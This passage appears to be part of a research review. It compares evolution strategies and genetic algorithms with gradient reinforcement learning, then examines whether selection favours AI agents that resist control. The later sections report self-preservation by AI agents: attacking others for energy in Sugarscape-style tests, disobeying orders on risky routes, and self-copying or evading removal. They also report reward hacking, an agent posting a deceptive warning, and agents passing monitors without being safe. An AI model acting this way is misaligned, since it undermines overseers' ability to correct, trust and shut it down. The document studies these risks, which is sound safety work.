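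Ge and Cheng also tested whether populations could recover from a disaster. They removed 97 per cent of the cells and counted a population as recovered if it reached 5,000 cells within 1,000 steps. None of the 54 populations recovered, although 50 still had survivors. The target was more than four times the 1,200 cells each test began with, so the result is weak evidence about which agents are more robust.

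These studies include almost no tests of agents outside their original world. Hamon and colleagues varied the amount of food and the number of competitors in their lab worlds, but the task was still to find food on a grid. Bejjani and colleagues started each run with random networks and report no test in which agents from one terrain had to live in another. Moving beach miners to a lake would be an easy first test, and if they rely on a fixed direction home, many should fail.

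Richer physics might let creatures evolve abilities that no designer listed as actions. *Microcosmos* (Tensen, Regan and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine in which creatures are elastic filaments that bend and push against a thick fluid. The first evolutionary experiments used neuroevolution and quality diversity search, and produced many ways of swimming and of moving in response to chemicals. The paper does not yet show what would evolve if survival were the only test.

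## Selection compared with gradient training, 2017 to 2026

Ge and Cheng's comparison of evolution with reinforcement learning was small and had no clear winner. Other researchers have run larger comparisons on tasks with a written score, at first on Atari games and simulated robots and since 2025 on language models. Unlike evolutionary methods, which need only the score, the reinforcement learning methods in these comparisons are gradient methods. They use backpropagation to calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the result, then adjust all the parameters at once.

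### Atari games and walking robots

Salimans and colleagues used evolution strategies to train networks on 51 Atari games and compared their scores with published results for A3C, a reinforcement learning method. Their networks did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28, often by a wide margin. They scored 11,200 on Kangaroo, where A3C scored 106, but only 9.5 on Breakout, where A3C scored 552.

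Evolution strategies used 1 billion frames of play per game and A3C used 320 million, but the amount of computation was about the same because evolution strategies skips backpropagation. Training on a game took about an hour with evolution strategies on 720 processors, while the A3C runs had taken a day. The work divides easily among computers because each one has the random seeds the others used, so it can reconstruct their perturbations and needs to receive only their scores. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 11 hours on 18 processor cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440.

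On simpler robots, evolution strategies needed almost eight times as much simulated experience as TRPO, another reinforcement learning method, to match its performance with a two-legged walker, but less than a third as much with a swimmer.

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a genetic algorithm, which is closer to ordinary selection because it doesn't estimate a gradient. The algorithm repeatedly copied and mutated the best networks, without crossover, in populations of 1,000 networks with about four million parameters each. The table shows six of the 13 games tested.

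| | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategies | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 7–10 days | 4 days | 1 hour | 1 or 4 hours | 1 or 4 hours |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 | 1,164 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 969 | 488 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 3,790 | 1,099 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,850 | 1,197 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 798 | 503 |
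| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 60 | 36 |

A3C had the best score on four of the 13 games. DQN (another reinforcement learning method), evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm each had the best score on three. The comparison is rough because DQN was trained on only a fifth as many frames and the A3C scores came from a different test procedure.

Random search, which generated networks at random and kept the best, beat A3C on six games, DQN on three and evolution strategies on three. Some of these games were evidently easy, and the better-known methods were bad at them. The genetic algorithm beat random search on every game, so repeated selection helped. On the humanoid task, however, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and produced a slightly worse walk.

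Such and colleagues also rebuilt Lehman and Stanley's hard maze as a task played from images. The genetic algorithm, evolution strategies and two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods all failed when they were rewarded for getting closer to the goal, because that reward was deceptive. The same genetic algorithm solved the maze when it selected for novelty.

### Fine-tuning language models

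In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, which researchers had widely assumed were too many for the method. Each update used only 30 perturbed copies of the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The usual method for reasoning tasks is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and uses backpropagation to make the above-average ones more likely.

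The main test was Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, and GRPO raised it by 21. Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution strategies settings for every model but tuned GRPO separately for each.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replied in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They repeated the test on two of the same models and got very different results for GRPO.

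| Countdown accuracy | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Much of the original advantage therefore probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues also tested three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO led in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by three or four points.

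Later studies found that the two methods performed similarly. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a newer four-billion-parameter model on four tasks, and 300 updates of evolution strategies beat GRPO on all of them, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same amount of computation. GRPO gained more when the model had one try at each question, while evolution strategies gained more when the model had 16 or 32 tries and needed only one correct answer.

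Two models can rank differently on these measures. A model with a 30 per cent chance of solving each question scores 30 per cent with one try and 99.7 per cent with 16, while a model that always solves the same 40 per cent of questions and never the rest scores 40 per cent with either. In the easier of two training settings, GRPO scored lower than the original model with both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons. It seems to make a model more reliable on questions it could already answer, but less likely to solve ones it had answered only occasionally.

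### What it costs

Evolution strategies needs less memory than backpropagation because it doesn't have to store intermediate results. But it is slow with large populations because every copy of the model needs a separate perturbation of every parameter. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which speeds this up by building each perturbation from much shorter lists of numbers. In the simplest version, multiplying two lists of 4,096 numbers produces the perturbation for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16.8 million entries. This made training about a hundred times faster for large models with large populations.

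Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, for a matrix of this width, the shortcut adds only about 0.1 per cent to the random error of the update if the score changes roughly linearly near the current parameters.

With equal hardware and time, EGGROLL reached 35 per cent on Countdown and GRPO reached 23 per cent. Both methods trained RWKV-7, whose design favours EGGROLL because it leaves more memory free for running many copies at once. On the more common Qwen models, the two methods performed about equally. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a 14-billion-parameter RWKV-7, for which GRPO needed too much memory. After 12 hours on 32 graphics processors, the model's accuracy rose from 13 to 30 per cent on one set of competition problems and from 7 to 33 per cent on another, but only from 11 to 13 per cent on a third.

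Evolution strategies is much less competitive for training from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL with a population of 1,048,576 to train a very small language model on text. It predicted text slightly better than a small model trained on the same amount of data by backpropagation with a basic form of gradient descent, but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Evolution strategies is now a reasonable choice for fine-tuning, especially when memory is limited, but nothing here suggests that it could replace gradient training for building the original model.

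### Improving when every copy is worse

Whether these results count as successes for selection is also debatable. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) compared each model with its 30 perturbed copies during fine-tuning. For much of the training, every copy scored worse than the model it came from, yet the model kept improving. Keeping the best copy each time would have made the model worse.

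Suppose, for example, that a model scores 100, and two opposite perturbations each lower its score by 10 points because they move so far from the current parameters. One also gains a point because it moves in a good direction, and the other loses a point, so they score 91 and 89. Comparing the scores still shows which direction is better. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, a step one-twentieth as long in that direction gains 0.05 points and loses 0.025, so the model improves to 100.025.

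Dailey and colleagues also tried taking a short step towards the best of the 30 copies. The model improved, but less than with the usual weighted average. In their analysis, averaging over N copies doesn't change the expected movement in the useful direction, but divides the random movement in other directions by √N.

A genetic algorithm has no such average. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports tests of both methods on an artificial problem with 128 parameters, varying how many of them affected the score. The genetic algorithm never found the target region when 32 or more parameters mattered. Evolution strategies found it in all 24 runs even when all 128 mattered, except on the most uneven versions of the problem. With so many parameters involved, even the genetic algorithm's best child was worse than its parent, and a larger population helped little.

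Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under fairly broad conditions, the evolution strategies update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters d grows, provided the noise shrinks faster than 1/√d. Evolution strategies, the most successful "evolutionary" method for large networks, is therefore close to gradient training, but it uses scores instead of backpropagation. Its results provide little evidence about selection in which the better individuals survive and reproduce.

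### Reward exploitation and forgetting

Qiu and colleagues suggested that evolution strategies is also less likely to exploit a misspecified reward. They trained a model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one, so a few meaningless symbols could score as well as the right word. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced such symbols when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never produced them, even though there was no such penalty.

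Their explanation is that evolution strategies improves the average score of many perturbed copies, so an exploit that breaks under a small change in the parameters adds little to that average. That seems plausible for fragile exploits, but averaging gives no protection against an exploit that most of the copies share. The experiment covered one reward and four runs per setting. Agents trained with evolution strategies have also exploited rewards in other work. The agent that found the Q\*bert bug came from *Back to Basics* (2018), which tested a simple form of the method on Atari.

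Selection among programs does not reliably prevent reward hacking either. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model mutates programs, which are then kept or discarded according to a written score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it for mathematics, found that reward hacking was frequent. One evolved program defined its own list type and redefined "length" for it. An AI critic caught many common loopholes before a run began, but new ones still appeared during the search.

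The evidence on forgetting is less favourable to evolution strategies. When Abdi and colleagues used them to train a model on Countdown, its accuracy on an older test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10 per cent from its peak, while the accuracy of a model trained with GRPO stayed stable. The forgetting continued after Countdown accuracy stopped improving at about 200 updates. Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in turn and found a more mixed pattern.

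| Test not used in training | Original model | After evolution strategies | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Evolution strategies changed the parameters about 90 times as much as GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space hardly affect the training score, so nothing corrects random movement along them. With learning rate α, d parameters, T updates and N copies, the expected distance moved is about

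√(α² × d × T / N)

For α = 0.00075, four billion parameters, 30 copies and 100 updates, the formula gives a distance of 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3. After all four tasks, or 400 updates, the formula gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.0.

Ba and colleagues argue that so much movement need not cause forgetting. They found that only the largest changes, a small share of the total, produced the gains on the training task, and that other abilities mostly survived under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets. Abdi's and Hoy's groups both used 200 examples per task, so this explanation may be right. Stopping sooner also seems to help, since Hoy and colleagues saw clear losses on earlier tasks with 300 updates per task but not with 100.

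### How much selection can learn in a generation

Selection is limited because it conveys little information. If each parent has two offspring and only the better half of the offspring survive, selection conveys about one bit per generation, as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question. Stricter selection conveys a little more. Keeping 20 of 100 networks conveys log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

David MacKay's 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* showed that recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, can raise the rate at which a population gains fitness. In MacKay's model, a genome has G bits, and its fitness is the number of bits in their good state. With mutation alone, a population gains at most about one good bit per generation. With recombination, it can gain a number of good bits per generation proportional to √G.

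If a genome has 10,000 bits and each has an even chance of being good, the number of good bits has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½), or 50. The better half of a population of such genomes averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting it gains about 40 good bits. Recombination combines good bits from different survivors and restores much of the variation, so the next generation can make a similar gain. Without recombination, a few lineages take over and the variation runs out. Further progress then depends on new mutations, most of which are harmful once the genome is fairly good.

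The result assumes a large population, thorough mixing, and bits that each contribute to fitness independently. The last assumption fails on the five-bit trap, where four good bits are worse than none. It is also doubtful for neural networks, since two networks may solve a task in different ways and a mixture of their parameters may not solve it. The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues had no recombination. In evolution strategies, each update combines parts of all the perturbations, which is somewhat like recombination.

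Reinforcement learning faces a similar limit when its only feedback is success or failure, because each result carries at most one bit of information. Training on text provides far more, because each word is a correct answer for the model to predict. This probably helps explain why evolving even a small language model from scratch took so much computation.

Fine-tuning may need much less information because the model has already learned most of what it needs. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 5,000 versions of a language model by randomly changing its parameters, then kept the best versions and combined their answers. On Countdown, this single round of selection was competitive with GRPO and evolution strategies. Picking one version out of 5,000 conveys only about 12 bits. Gan and Isola also found that random changes to larger models were more often useful.

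*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 random changes at each of several sizes. On school mathematics problems, it found changes that still helped on new questions in 12 of 18 models, but it found none in any model for three behaviours that required more precise changes. In these experiments, random variation and selection worked well when gradient training had already brought the model close to the desired behaviour.

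### Robustness to mutation and to new surroundings

Selection can make agents more robust to changes in their own code or parameters. In 2001 Wilke, Wang and colleagues evolved 40 pairs of populations in Avida. The two populations in each pair had the same ancestor, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the main genotype from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When these genotypes competed at various mutation rates, the faster copier in all 12 pairs won when mutations were rare but lost when they were common.

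Wilke and colleagues called this "survival of the flattest". If almost any mutation ruins a fast copier, it is on a narrow fitness peak, and at high mutation rates most of its offspring are much less fit. The slower copier is on a flatter peak, so its mutated offspring do nearly as well as it does.

Evolution strategies similarly tends to find policies that tolerate changes to their parameters, because it increases the average score of many randomly perturbed copies of a policy. In 2018, *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, by Lehman, Chen, Clune and Stanley, showed that simulated humanoids trained by evolution strategies kept walking after random parameter changes that badly affected those trained by a gradient-based reinforcement learning method.

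Neither experiment shows that the agents would cope better with a changed environment. Suppose a walker has a sensor for stumps but trains only on flat ground, where the sensor always reads zero. Changing the parameter that connects the sensor to the legs then has no effect on the score, so the walker is robust to such changes. But selection has not favored walkers that lift a leg when a stump appears.

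Robustness to parameter changes and robustness to changes of environment sometimes overlap. Making every sensor reading 10 per cent stronger has the same effect as making every connection from the sensors 10 per cent stronger, so a policy that tolerates one tolerates the other. Most changes of environment have no equivalent change in parameters. Qiu and colleagues suggest that robustness to parameter changes also protects language models against adversarial attacks, which alter the input, but their experiments don't test this. There is better evidence that varying the environment during training, as regret-based curricula do, makes policies robust to new environments.

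### The argument from biological evolution

Another argument for selection is that biological evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so a similar process in a computer should be able to do it again. In the 2019 paper *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, developed this argument into a research programme for "AI-generating algorithms", which would search for general intelligence instead of having people build it piece by piece. Clune proposed automating the design of neural networks, the design of their learning algorithms, and the creation of training environments. POET is an attempt at the last of these.

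Clune also argued that learned solutions tend to replace hand-designed ones as computing power grows, as happened with image-recognition features. This trend supports automating more of the design, but it isn't a reason to prefer selection to gradients, and Clune allowed for either. The argument for selection in particular depends on the biological example.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined how much that example proves, focusing mainly on observer selection. Whether intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion billion, a large enough universe will contain intelligent observers, and all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. Our existence therefore doesn't straightforwardly show that evolution is likely to produce intelligence.

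Evidence from other species partly answers the objection. Octopuses and crows also solve problems, and their lineages split from ours long before humans appeared. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so observer selection doesn't explain why octopuses are clever. This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to problem-solving doesn't require extraordinary luck. Earlier steps, such as the origin of complex cells, and the later step to human-level intelligence may still have required it. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection can be answered wholly or in part, depending on disputed principles about how to reason from one's own existence.

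Even if evolution was likely to succeed, repeating it could take far too much computation. As a rough illustration, suppose 10²⁵ neurons were alive at any time over a billion years, and simulating each takes 1,000 operations per second. Simulating that history in one year would take a computer capable of 10³⁷ operations per second. An exascale supercomputer performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, and a machine a thousand times as fast would need 10¹⁶ years. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in.

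Engineers would not have to repeat all of biological evolution, which was not directed at intelligence and mostly selected for other traits, such as resistance to disease. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a search directed at intelligence could avoid much of this waste, though nobody knows how much. But someone would have to write a fitness function for intelligence to direct the search, and biological evolution never needed one.

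## Whether selection favours agents that resist control, 2020 to 2026

Biological evolution produced intelligence, but it also produced animals that deceive, fight and resist capture. If selection also shapes AI systems, it might favour similar traits in them. The concern isn't limited to deliberate evolutionary training, because companies also copy successful AI systems and drop unsuccessful ones.

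### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here means that an agent's behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

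1. Individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many kinds of agent.
2. Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing systems or reuse their designs and training data. Exact copying isn't necessary.
3. Some variants spread more than others. Customers adopt the agents they prefer, and competitors imitate them.

An agent can spread by being useful or by merely appearing useful. Agents that are harder to switch off will last longer. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law, so it will sometimes get better results. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies to favour such agents and supervise them less. Careful developers can't prevent this on their own, because less careful ones will build agents that outcompete theirs.

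Small advantages compound, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1 per cent of agents are "entrenched", meaning they are so tightly built into a company's work that removing them is inconvenient. Each year companies retire half of the ordinary agents but only a fifth of the entrenched ones, and replace them with copies of the survivors. The ratio of entrenched to ordinary agents then grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, a year. After ten years, about 53 per cent of agents are entrenched, even though nobody intended this.

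### Breeding and going feral

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's three conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, they resemble their parents, and some leave more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people kill dogs that attack them or prevent them from breeding. Blind selection, where nobody chooses the parents, usually produces selfishness, but under domestication the result depends on what the breeder wants.

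Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral AI by who controls its reproduction. So far, they argue, AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, they would have "gone feral", which Boudry and Friederich agree would be dangerous. They also warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI.

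Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition amounts to blind selection. Airlines and nuclear power companies compete too, and both industries became safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and even its developers don't understand its inner workings. But breeders shaped animals for centuries without knowing anything about genes.

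This is a strong reply to the claim that selection as such produces selfishness, but it works only if the breeder can see the unwanted trait. Any agents with the trait that the breeder misses will be parents of the next generation. In the example above, entrenched agents would become rarer only if developers also found and withdrew more than 37.5 per cent of those that survived each year's retirements.

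Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might hide its selfishness to pass selection. They object that this argument is circular, because such an AI would have to be selfish already. Their objection is incomplete, because Ofria's organisms in Avida evolved to stop copying themselves when tested even though they had no aims to hide.

Commercial AI could face similar selection if systems must pass a safety test and then spread according to how much customers use them. But Ofria's organisms copied themselves over many generations, while AI companies decide on each release and can retrain a model that misbehaves.

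### The disputed facts about deployment

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in *Evolvable AI*. They accept the distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios but think AI development is moving towards the second. Boudry disputes this in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He made the same case in a shorter commentary, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). Both sides want to prevent uncontrolled evolution of AI and disagree mainly about how close it is.

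Researchers disagree about how much control anyone has over the copying of AI models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can copy and modify it. Müller and colleagues think that a crowd of users, hobbyists and competitors, all selecting for different things, looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry replies that it looks like many farms, since thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan, and argues that the users' varied goals make it less likely that one selfish type will take over everywhere. By this standard, the important measure is how many copies arise without anyone deciding to make them.

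They also disagree about whether selecting for useful traits weakens control. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to manage, but people select AI for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues argue that humans control other species because of their own superior cognitive ability. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which became far better than any human without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability alone doesn't create a wish to dominate, but it is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to run commands, spend money and copy files.

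Müller and colleagues point out that developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and that this may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For instance, a system that passes a million independent trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about three in a million, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Over a billion tasks, that would mean about 3,000 failures. Boudry answers that deception lowers a model's chance of being copied, because AI companies retrain models that deceive, but this applies only to deception that the companies notice.

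Evidence that models flatter their users fits both views, so it doesn't settle the dispute. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich. It argues that developers select AI for usefulness and that this makes it submissive, even to the point of flattering its users. But Hendrycks also predicted flattery, as a way for AI to appear useful. A flattering agent is obedient in one sense, but it is also harder to correct because its user hears less about what is going wrong.

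Müller and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that the threat is near. In the first, from 2025, AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. In the second, from 2026, models broke into other computers to copy themselves. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. Evolution also requires more than copying. The copies must differ in ways they pass on, and enough of them must survive for selection to act over many generations.

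Boudry nevertheless thinks it plausible that self-copying AI will eventually escape human control, by accident or because somebody releases it. Müller and colleagues warn that any incomplete attempt to remove it would favour the copies best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never ended in catastrophe.

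Boudry has the better case about the present. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues give as an example of AI moving towards an ecosystem, chooses parents largely by their scores on benchmarks that people selected. The case about the future is less reassuring because it relies on defenders keeping up with attackers that may be more capable than any computer virus so far.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *Evolvable AI* calls for the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators first need a way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need such controls. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines both the model and the whole system around it.

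### Creativity and control

In a 2020 paper, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman described a tension between control and creativity in open-ended training. An open-ended system is valuable because it produces things its designers didn't foresee, but this also makes its output hard to predict or control. Limiting the search to results already known to be safe would remove much of the point of running it. Unwanted behaviour is also harder to select against, because the designers may not know which behaviours to look for.

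Hughes and colleagues propose that people should be able to guide open-ended systems and understand what they produce. Under their definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from its products. Keeping the products understandable would therefore serve both safety and open-endedness, though it could mean slowing the system to a pace people can follow.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, by Sheth and colleagues, argues that continual change makes open-ended systems hard to keep aligned, predictable and under control. An agent that passes a test before release may later have very different descendants, so a single check isn't enough. Continuous monitoring helps, but if its results also decide which agents survive, it becomes part of the fitness function, and selection can then favour agents that pass the monitoring without being safe.

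### Language-model agents that can starve

The dispute so far rests mostly on analogies. Some researchers have instead put language models in simulated worlds where agents can run out of energy and die. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still, and gains 50 when it finds food. The prompt includes these rules, a warning that an agent without energy will die, and a statement that agents can share energy or kill others to take theirs. It doesn't include an instruction to survive.

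In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers then repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

In another test, the prompt told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a poison area, in which case the prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would soon die.

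| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
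| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, probably absorbed from human writing. They also suggest that larger models are more aggressive, but the table gives little support for that, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. The poisoned route is the closer test of whether agents resist control. There, the models the researchers class as larger always obeyed, even though obeying was supposed to kill them.

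Turning back may not show a wish to live, either, because an agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure cannot finish the task. The models that always obeyed advanced about 7 cells on the poisoned route and 13 or 14 on the safe one, which suggests that the poison stopped them sooner.

The extra sentence calling the world a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent, although the rules and the model's energy were the same in both versions. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed instinct. Masumori and Ikegami read the drop as a sign that the attacks under the standard prompt were real attempts to survive. Boudry's explanation, that a language model continues whatever kind of story the prompt has set up, fits the result at least as well, because stories about starvation often contain violence.

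There were also probably only six trials per condition, since all the rates are multiples of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times with one prompt and once with the other, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

Selection cannot explain any of these results. The two-agent and treasure tests involved no generations. In a separate experiment, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced freely and their population grew exponentially, but parents and offspring had the same model and basic rules, so there were no inherited differences for natural selection to act on.

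### Personalities that parents pass on

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, adds inheritance. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, and each agent lives for at most 100 steps. All use the same language model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Agents can give energy to others, take it from them, reproduce, and leave written notes that stay in the world after they die.

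Every agent's prompt lists numerical personality traits, including honesty, agreeableness and dominance, which mostly run from −1 to 1. A child inherits its parent's numbers, each of which has a 50% chance of mutating by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. This meets Lewontin's conditions if the traits affect how many children an agent has. Dominant agents could, for example, take more food and have more offspring.

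Antagonism was rare. When a separate AI model labelled the agents' logs, sharing appeared more often than fighting or deception. But one agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its recorded reasoning that it hoped to keep others away. In another run, agents wrote notes ordering everyone to report to a command hub, and others answered with manifestos for independence.

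These agents were more aggressive when food was plentiful than when it was scarce, although the agents with plentiful food also had a longer memory, which may have contributed. Aggression was most common when agents couldn't read each other's notes. Both findings differ from the Sugarscape result. This difference suggests that attack rates under scarcity depend heavily on the model and on other features of the simulated world.

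The prompt again had a large effect. The main version ended by telling agents they had "no set goal" and could explore, survive, cooperate, compete or fight, and populations lasted 1,671 steps on average. When the ending instead encouraged creativity and risk-taking, agents wrote many notes, neglected food and reproduction, and died out after 108 steps on average. A paragraph about creativity would probably not have overridden a strong survival instinct so easily.

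The main results compare conditions and trace how the notes developed, so they don't show whether selection made agents more dominant or less honest. A change in the average trait wouldn't prove that selection was responsible. A population that lasts 1,671 steps must contain lines of descent at least 16 births long. Over 16 births, mutation alone would move a trait by a standard deviation of about 0.85 if its range were unlimited. A single family that did well by luck could therefore make the whole population look as if it had been selected for dominance.

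Selection could change only the list of traits, because the model's weights stayed fixed. Nobody gave the agents orders from outside the world, so they had no human control to resist.

### Separating selection from training and prompts

The text the model learned from, the wording of the prompt, and selection among the agents could each make these agents try to preserve themselves. An experiment could separate the effects of these three causes.

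1. Give each agent something heritable that affects its behaviour, such as a paragraph of instructions or a small set of adjustable weights, and mutate it at every birth.
2. Run several populations in the same world. In some, agents reproduce when they have gathered enough energy. Others are neutral copies like those of Bedau and colleagues, with random births and deaths. In a third group, a breeder picks parents for doing their tasks and obeying instructions.
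3. Repeat the runs with different language models, and with prompts that describe death and attack in neutral words.
4. Every few generations, copy some agents into a separate test in which an operator tells them to stop, give up their energy or accept deletion. The results must not affect which agents reproduce.

If training or the prompt causes resistance, it will appear in the first generation and vary with the model or the prompt's wording. If selection causes it, resistance should grow over the generations in the group where agents compete and stay roughly level in the group where births are random. The third group tests the comparison with dog breeding. If its agents obey the breeder but disobey in the separate test, selection has favoured passing the breeder's test rather than obedience itself.

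*TerraLingua* comes close to this design, and its code and data are public, but the random births, the breeder and the obedience test would have to be added. The survival simulations with small networks have the advantage that selection changes the weights themselves and no training text is involved, but their agents can't understand or refuse instructions.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the Sugarscape tests. Reliably detecting a fall in obedience from 90 to 80 per cent takes about 200 independent trials in each group. Agents from the same run are often too closely related to count as independent, so most of those trials would have to come from separate populations.
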